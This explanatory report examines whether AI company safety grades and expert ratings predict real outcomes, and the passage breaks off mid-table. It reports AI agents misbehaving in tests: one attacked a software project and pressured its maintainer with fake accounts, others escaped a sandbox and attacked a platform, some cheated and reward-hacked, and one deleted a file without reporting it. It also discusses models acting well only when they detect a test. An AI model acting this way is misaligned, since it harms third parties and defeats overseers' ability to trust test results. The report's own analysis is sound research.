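Small counts are a poor guide to underlying risk. Suppose one company averages two severe incidents a year and another averages one. If incidents occur independently, the riskier company will have more of them in only about 61 percent of years. The problem is worse for catastrophes. A company that averaged one a year would have about a 5 percent chance of having none in three years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so three years without a catastrophe do not show that a company is safe.

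Companies also differ in how many people use their models and for what. In an invented example, a company with a billion users has 20 incidents and one with 50 million users has five:

20 ÷ 1,000 million users = 0.02 per million

5 ÷ 50 million users = 0.10 per million

The smaller company has a quarter as many incidents as the larger one, but five times the rate. Even the rate could be misleading if one company's customers mostly ask for recipes and the other company's customers let agents change their files.

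Finally, transparent companies report more incidents. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, a misconfigured cybersecurity test had connected Claude to the open internet after telling it that it was in a simulation. A company that never searched its transcripts might have reported no incidents, and a simple count of incidents would make it look safer than Anthropic.

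### Did the companies keep their promises?

Promises are easier to check than harm, because the company has set the standard itself. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its written commitment to share test results. That fits the D- the Future of Life Institute had given xAI in December 2024, seven months before the release. But Google DeepMind, which ranked second in that edition, also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a model card. Together, the two cases are weak support for the ranking at best.

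The retreat from promises to pause is more damaging to the case that grades predict behavior. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. These four companies had the best overall grades in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries stop at the same time.

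Companies' retreat from their pledges is evidence against using a safety framework to forecast what a company will do under pressure. In SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues apply a standard that calls for a commitment to pause when safeguards fall short, and a company can earn credit for that commitment shortly before abandoning it. The retreat is much weaker evidence that the grades rank companies in the wrong order. Mistral had no published framework, so it had no framework pledge to weaken. A tally of weakened pledges would put the best-graded companies last, largely because they had promised more.

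A fairer measure would be the share of promises a company kept out of those that came due. That is hard to calculate because companies often promise only to "consider" an action. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to predict what companies will decide or to tell afterward whether they kept their commitments.

A company can also do more than its weakened pledge requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a slowdown that followed a security incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Someone who had read only the framework could not have confidently predicted either decision.

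### Incidents at the top of the ranking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of them to its Claude Mythos 5 model, which AISI had run 43 times:

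Mythos 5: 9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21 percent

all other models: 1 ÷ 79 ≈ 1 percent

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

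The incident is a fair test in one respect, since the index's reviewers stopped receiving evidence on June 3 and could not have known about it. AISI also gave the models the same challenge, which avoids the problem of unequal exposure. The incident is clear evidence against the idea that the company with the top grade has the best-behaved models.

The incident is weaker evidence against Anthropic's C+ itself, which mostly covers company practices. AISI had turned off safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases and had chosen to leave internet access on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially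 prominent in Mythos 5. To show that the index had ranked Anthropic too high, someone would have to run the same simulations on models from all nine companies.

In OpenAI's most serious incident, in July 2026, its agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The index had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so this failure during a risk test is some evidence against that grade.

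The panel's written advice gave better warning of the attack than its letter grade, a C+. The panel recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using its models internally before broad internal use. This was not quite a prediction, because the attack came from a test and not from everyday internal use.

The September pause is harder to score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped work after a research model gained limited internet access. The access was a containment failure, but stopping work and disclosing the incident were good practice, so the score depends on whether a researcher counts incidents or responses to danger.

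These incidents also depend on how capable the models are. A weaker agent might cause less trouble only because it can't find a way out of a test environment. The three companies with the best grades also make some of the most capable models, so companies with good grades could have more of these incidents even if the grades accurately describe their precautions. The index also gives credit for letting outsiders test models, and outside testing revealed the Mythos 5 incident.

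### How newer models behave in tests

Standard tests avoid some of these problems because a tester can give every model the same tasks. But a yes-or-no result can't support or refute a ranking if it is the same for every model. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI test cheated on hacking tasks.

The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often models cheat through reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored or does something it shouldn't to finish a task. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. The firm keeps the test items private so that companies can't train their models on them.

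These are the results for five of the nine companies in the index, next to their July grades:

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5; 14.1% for Opus 5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra; 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 8.0% to 19.5% for Gemini 4 models; 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
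| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 50.9% for Grok 4.7 |

Most of the figures come from Gray Swan and Faisal. Faisal gives only a range for the four open-weight models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Z.ai among the makers of those models.

If each company's best result represents it, the order matches the grades except that Anthropic and OpenAI trade places:

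ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.90

Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match at least this well. This is the best available evidence for the grades, and the newest models in the test came out months after the panel stopped collecting evidence. But the result depends on which model represents a company. With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Google's best model, the correlation falls to 0.60, which 21 of the 120 orders would equal or beat. A company grade also can't help a customer choose between two Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, which were released six days apart and cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 percent of runs, respectively.

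How companies compare also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The research group FAR.AI tested how cheaply an attacker could get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's and Google's each broke for under $300. The two companies whose safeguards held also have the best grades of the four, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

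Some outcome measures are open to the same objections as the grades. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It tests open-weight models without the safety filters that a customer might add. That is reasonable for judging what a malicious user could do, but Mistral could object to it for the same reasons it objected to its F. Agreement between this index and the *AI Safety Index* might therefore partly reflect shared assumptions about open models.

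Even a strong correlation between grades and later test results wouldn't show that good policies make models behave better. The institute's panel already sees benchmark results, so its grades may predict how a company's next model behaves mainly because they reflect how the last one did. Large safety teams could also produce both good documents and well-behaved models. A useful study would check whether grades improve on a simple forecast, such as that a company's next model will behave about as well as its current one.

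### Crash tests and restaurant grades

Car safety ratings are an example of successful prediction. In 1994, Charles Kahane of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration studied head-on collisions between cars that the government had crash-tested. When two cars of equal weight collided, the belted driver of the car with the better test result was on average 20 to 25 percent less likely to die. Comparing drivers in the same crash makes differences in roads and mileage matter much less.

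Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund (2011) tested whether the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's side-crash ratings predict driver deaths. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor." The reduction was 64 percent for the second-best rating and 49 percent for the third.

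The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades looked similar at first. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness there with those in the rest of California and concluded that the grades had reduced admissions by 20 percent. They tested whether publishing grades improves hygiene, not whether restaurants graded A make fewer people ill than those graded C.

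Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the question with corrected data and a longer period, and the original result did not hold up. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the grades began. Illness was bound to fall afterward, and it fell by similar amounts in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The makers of an AI scorecard could make the same mistake by claiming credit if incidents fell after a bad year.

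Ho had already found, in a 2012 study of inspections in ten US jurisdictions, that a New York restaurant's score was a poor guide to its score at the next inspection. A score that poorly predicts the next score is unlikely to predict food poisoning cases, which are rare and hard to trace.

Ratings of companies are a closer comparison. Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2009) tested environmental ratings from the firm KLD, which listed companies' "concerns" and "strengths" separately. Companies with more concerns, such as past violations, polluted slightly more and broke more rules in later years. The strengths, which gave credit for good practices, did not predict either outcome. Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker (2010) found that commercial ratings of corporate governance predicted lawsuits, corrected accounts and company performance poorly or not at all.

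Crash testers have several advantages over those who grade AI companies. They produce their own evidence by crashing cars, and the forces in the tests are close to those that kill people on the road. Police record deaths whether or not the manufacturer is open about them, and there are enough deaths to compare many models. The ratings also cover only survival in a certain kind of crash, not the chance of having one.

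AI company grades resemble the governance ratings more than they resemble crash tests. Reviewers read a great deal about policies and promises, and the outcome that the grades would predict is often undefined. If the KLD result carries over, records of past harm should predict later harm better than credit for written policies does, so the index's grades for current harms should be more predictive than its grades for safety frameworks. Nobody has tested this. Gray Swan's tests, which are closer in design to a crash test, would be one place to start.

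### When a grade changes the company

Publishing a grade can change the behavior it predicts, which makes its accuracy hard to test. Suppose a company with an A is on course for two serious incidents next year, and a company with an F is on course for ten. The second company is embarrassed by its grade, hires more safety staff, and has only two incidents. A researcher would then find no relationship between grade and outcome, even though the F was accurate when it was published and publishing it prevented eight incidents.

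Chatterji and Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor first ratings from KLD later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. Stelling and colleagues expect AI companies to respond to ratings too, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

Companies may also improve only what the graders look at. After the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test that strikes the front corner on the driver's side, manufacturers strengthened that side of the car. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs rated "good" on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for the same rating. An AI company could similarly improve its safety documents without improving its practices, and grades that reward those documents would then predict its behavior less well than before.

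The AI evidence so far shows changes in paperwork more clearly than changes in conduct. Axios reports Max Tegmark as saying that companies at first had little or no interest in the institute's survey, and that more than half now answer it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published fuller safety frameworks, but four of the five weakened their pause pledges over the same period. The fuller frameworks may owe more to legal deadlines then approaching in the United States and Europe than to any scorecard.

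Graders could avoid this problem by grading some companies privately and comparing the grades with what those companies do before the grades are published. The graders would lose a year or more of the public pressure they want to create.

### When the grader helped write the policy

SaferAI had a conflict of interest when it rated G42, because it had helped write the framework it was grading. It ranked the framework third, at 24 percent, and a loss of 4 points would have put G42 behind Meta. Even without favoritism, SaferAI's knowledge of its own criteria may have helped G42 earn points for a better document, and such points would be weak evidence about whether G42 will follow the framework.

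SaferAI's help may still have made G42 safer, if the company follows the advice. SaferAI's defenders could argue that few people understand AI risk management well enough to write or grade a framework, so some overlap is hard to avoid. SaferAI disclosed its role, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how many of the 24 points to discount.

Evidence from bond ratings suggests that conflicts of interest can change scores even at established firms. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose to about the same level. No public evidence suggests that money affected G42's score, but the study shows why a grader's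 good intentions aren't enough to rule out such an effect.

The organizations that measure outcomes have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on such conflicts, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop the list of risks that accompanies Artificial Analysis' index. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic investigated its own model and AISI investigated a test it had set up. Both published their findings on the same day, so readers can at least check one account against the other.

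None of the other three company scorecards from 2025 grades G42. An outside rater could rescore its framework to check whether the 24 percent is too high. To find out whether the framework predicts G42's behavior, someone would have to observe what the company does when a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds.

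## Do expert ratings predict which safety techniques work?

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly tests whether expert ratings predict which safety techniques work. Such a study would have to collect expert ratings of a set of techniques, test them all, including the ones the experts disliked, and compare the ratings with the results. One study from August 2026 collected expert ratings of safety proposals but did not carry out the proposals, and another from the same month tested safety techniques but did not report any earlier ratings of them. Studies of machine learning in general, and of research grants, have compared ratings with results, and the ratings predicted the results weakly at best.

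### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

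The test leaves out most of these judgments. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the "correct" answer for each is that one researcher's preference.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well a human expert would do by using scores from researchers who had judged the same proposals as a first researcher but had not discussed them with that person. Excluding ties, these scores favored the same proposal as the first researcher in 77 percent of 85 pairs, all of which the first researcher had confidently judged to be clearly unequal. When researchers compared proposals for the same question, before any discussion and at any level of confidence, they agreed only 53 percent of the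 time, which is about chance. For a funder who has already rejected the obviously weak applications, agreement may be closer to 53 percent than to 77.

Agreement also doesn't show that the experts are right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really would work better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

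p ≈ 0.87 or p ≈ 0.13

Experts would agree on 77 percent of pairs if they were each right either 87 percent or 13 percent of the time. The agreement rate alone can't rule out the lower figure, though it is far-fetched. A more realistic worry is that the experts might share a mistake, since all ten came from one fellowship program and one research center and have probably read many of the same papers.

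Judging from the recorded discussions, 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could settle these, but not the 21 percent in which the experts weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. In another 17 percent, one expert had misread the proposal.

They also worked quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough for "a considered opinion." That figure matches the schedule, in which 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion covered 15 proposals. Ten minutes is much more than the 15 seconds per statement in the 2023 survey of safety practices, but it is not much time to judge a research project that could take months.

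The AI models did worse than the human estimate. Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' preferences on 60 percent of pairs at maximum reasoning effort, but only 48 percent at low effort. The other models scored too close to 50 percent to distinguish from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

Even a clearly low score would be hard to interpret, because a model that could predict experimental results better than the researchers would lose a point every time it correctly disagreed with them. Some of the models' errors do look like real misjudgments, though. The models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question, but this was on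 only 18 pairs.

Models look much better when they are scored on results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight problems typical of advanced AI development. The models and experts designed series of experiments, which an AI agent carried out, and were scored on how much computing power the experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

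This is a reason not to treat expert preference as the upper limit of good judgment, but it doesn't contradict TASTE. The tasks were not specifically about safety, and a researcher who sees each result before planning the next experiment has an easier job than one who must judge a whole project in advance.

### Thirty human ideas against an AI search

The other August study did measure results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them for about 30 minutes each and used the scores to plan the next attempt, for up to 48 hours. On each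 benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, had each published on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

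The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each result, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 tries. If all the methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four human ideas about 3 points better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Noise can't explain everything, since the agents' top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

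Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. That contrast may overstate the agents' advantage. A similar chart in the paper compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, and the best human idea did considerably better than the average.

Chen and colleagues mention implementing "each accepted idea," so someone presumably screened the ideas before the experiments, but the paper's main text reports no ratings. The study therefore can't show whether experts would have rated the successful ideas higher than the unsuccessful ones.

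It does contain some indirect evidence about expert judgment. A researcher who submits an idea expects it to work, and many of the submitted ideas failed. On reward hacking, social bias and power seeking, none of the ten human ideas scored above zero. Some may have been better than their score suggests, because an idea got a zero if it damaged the model's general abilities or did not improve every safety benchmark. The one idea on power seeking, for example, improved safety but failed the check on general abilities.

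Chen and colleagues also had the agents start from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance on where to start made no detectable difference. However, the agents in both groups had read the same research literature, so both were already drawing on human judgment about what to try.

Ratings are hard to check against outcomes because a rating can seem to predict success when it only tracks something else, such as how much feedback the agents had received. When an AI model rated how complex each method was, the more complex methods had higher scores. But complexity and scores both rose as a run went on, and among methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship weakened or reversed.

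Ratings of novelty had mixed success at predicting which methods worked. When the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough, the winning method did much better in a simulated audit for power seeking but worse in one for sycophancy.

The study's 1,601 short papers are well suited to testing whether expert ratings predict results. The agents had to describe each method in a paper before seeing its result, and they could not change the paper afterward. Experts could rate a sample of these papers without seeing the scores. The sample would leave out ideas the agents rejected, since each agent ranked several candidates and tested only the one it ranked highest.

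### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers in natural language processing have compared ratings of ideas before and after someone tried them. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from one of the two groups. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

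Scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI-generated ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas came out ahead. The first reviewers had apparently overrated AI-generated ideas that sounded better than they were. TASTE's ratings may have the same problem, because an AI model wrote every proposal. The comparison is an imperfect test of prediction, because the later scores were also expert opinions, although those experts could see the experimental results.

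Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead. They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Their full test set had 1,585 pairs. They also recruited 25 experts to judge a smaller set of pairs from natural language processing, and compared them with an AI system that they had trained on the outcomes of about 6,000 other pairs:

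| Who predicted | Which pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Natural language processing | 48.9% |
| Trained AI system | Natural language processing | 64.4% |
| Trained AI system | Full test set | 77% |
| Trained AI system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than chance. Their score corresponds to 22 correct answers out of 45, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. They may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect, but their accuracy was clearly below 80 percent. Without special training, OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, also did no better than chance on the full test set.

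The system's 77 percent equals the human figure in TASTE, but it is a much stronger result because it measures agreement with experiments rather than with other people's opinions. The result also suggests that people find these predictions hard partly because they rarely get feedback. A researcher might see the outcomes of a few dozen projects in several years, while the system learned from thousands. The test was still easier than a funder's task in one respect, because ideas that fail completely often never get published.

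### Grants and the missing rejects

Expert ratings have a longer record in grant review. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact publications. The pattern held after they adjusted for the applicants' publication records and institutions, so reviewers seem to have noticed something about the proposals themselves.

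Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 percent. Within that group, scores were poor predictors of which grants would be productive. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may be able to tell a good proposal from a mediocre one but not an excellent one from a very good one, which is often the choice a funder with little money has to make.

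The relationship looks weak partly because studies of funded grants leave out most low-scoring applications. Suppose that scores and results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. Among the top fifth of scores, the correlation would be about 0.26. Reviewers can therefore predict results better than a study of funded grants suggests. This is hard to check, because most rejected projects don't happen, or happen later with other funding and in another form.

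AI safety funders have the same problem with techniques that nobody pays to test. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in safety research, because a paper can be widely cited without making any model safer.

### Experts' record on AI progress

A rating of a safety technique often depends on a forecast of how soon AI systems will become dangerous and what they will be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about world events, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

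| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
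| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some were Todd's own, so they are not a random sample. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and so far they have been right. But the errors in the capability forecasts were large and mostly in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts would not have fixed them.

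If experts all misjudge the speed of AI progress, their ranking of techniques stays the same as long as they underestimate the danger equally for every technique. The ranking can change when some techniques take longer than others to produce results. An expert who expects 20 years of slow progress might prefer basic theory, while one who expects three years might prefer a monitoring tool that already works. O'Brien and colleagues collected expert ratings of research areas in the winter of 2024–25, around the time of the survey that put a major mathematical result in the 2050s. Some of the ratings may have reflected similar expectations about AI progress.

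It is also hard to know whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a large tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters and specialists both clearly beat educated members of the public, but the differences in accuracy among the tournament's own groups were small and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so their record is a poor reason to trust them about a catastrophe, which would also be unlikely.

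### Risks with no result to check

Experts might not be able to predict which technique will prevent a disaster, even if they could predict which will reduce sycophancy on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. For these failures, the agents have no score to improve, and experts have no outcome to check their ratings against.

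Very rare failures are hard to measure even with a good test. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a single failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03 percent

A model with a failure rate just under 0.03% would still fail about 3,000 times in 10 million similar requests. Two techniques could both get a perfect score on the test even if one left a hundred times as many failures as the other, so the test wouldn't show that an expert who preferred the better one was right.

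A technique that works in testing may also stop working when conditions change. Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. In an early trial, an AI agent brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores. These results are good evidence that the methods carry over to larger models for the same kinds of failure. But the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A technique can also teach a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test. In some experiments, the researchers rejected methods that made models more likely to notice they were being tested, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

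Without results, people have to rely on arguments and expert agreement. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this reliance could lead researchers to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is deliberately sabotaging their work. Research that is hard to check will contain unnoticed errors, whether people or AI agents do it. Bowkis and colleagues add that these errors are likely to be related, because studies share assumptions, human researchers share biases, and AI agents share training data. Ten studies that share a false assumption may therefore look like strong evidence for a technique but provide little more evidence than one study would.

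Experts' record on measurable failures is still relevant, since there is little reason to trust their predictions of harder ones if they can't predict these. But a good record would be weaker evidence that they can predict rare or future risks, because experts can learn only from mistakes they find out about. Some forecasts about future models could be checked within months. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of models, using only what was known about the current one. Human experts could make the same predictions before each release.

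## Which methods make expert ratings more dependable?

Experts will keep rating dangers that nobody can measure in advance, so it matters how researchers collect and combine their ratings. Several methods from other fields remove some of the errors, but they cannot make up for knowledge that all the experts lack.

### Rating, seeing other people's reasons, and rating again

In a Delphi study, experts rate items separately, see everyone's ratings and reasons without names, and then rate again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing the other responses lets experts who misread a question correct their answers. Disagreement that remains after several rounds is more likely to reflect a real difference of opinion.

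*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study with three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they were familiar with, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, compared with about five per research area for O'Brien and colleagues.

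Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic," meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The experts did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic" ones. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven groups and 14 economic sectors are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Between rounds, they received the written comments, summaries of those comments, and charts of the ratings.

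On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions and a 12 percent chance with them. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 percent without the precautions, and five stayed above 10 percent with them.

The experts largely agreed that the public and AI users are most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose models are most responsible. They agreed much less about cases near the middle of the scale. Ratings of a group's vulnerability to a risk reached consensus in 81 percent of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable," but in only 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable."

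The definition of consensus may explain part of that contrast. Consensus required at least 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it exactly (the supplement puts the second threshold at 50 percent). If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the ratings must be 5s, which nearly meets the second requirement, but a median of 3 does not guarantee that half the ratings are 3s.

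The experts also continued to disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. When each picked their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent. The study's main text doesn't report how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback helped. The later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but may have anchored people to those answers.

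The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, and written comments showed that experts rating that risk had interpreted the question differently. The researchers left those ratings out of the main charts, but they would probably have included them if they had collected only numbers.

More rounds of rating can't fix a flawed scale. This study's scale has no category for a financial loss of $50 billion, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. More rounds also can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated precautions only as a package, and each may have imagined a different package.

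Some researchers who model AI risk use a shorter version of Delphi, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a form in which experts make an estimate alone, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again, without having to agree. The discussion is meant to let them clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical AI model could solve. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware.

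A question like that leaves much less room for interpretation than "How effective are audits?" But asking specific questions means asking many more of them. One ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert has to make 50 separate estimates, with ranges and reasons for each.

### Giving accurate experts more weight

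Delphi studies usually count every expert equally. The classical model, which the risk researcher Roger Cooke developed, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organizers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains the scoring with ten test questions. An expert whose ranges are right should miss about one, and would miss three or more by bad luck only 7 percent of the time and four or more about 1 percent of the time. A simple version of the accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would miss at least as many questions as the expert being scored. The full version also checks whether true values fall above and below the expert's medians about equally often. The model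 multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

In an invented example, Expert A gives wide ranges and misses one question, while Expert B gives narrow ranges and misses four:

| | Misses | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 of 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 94% |
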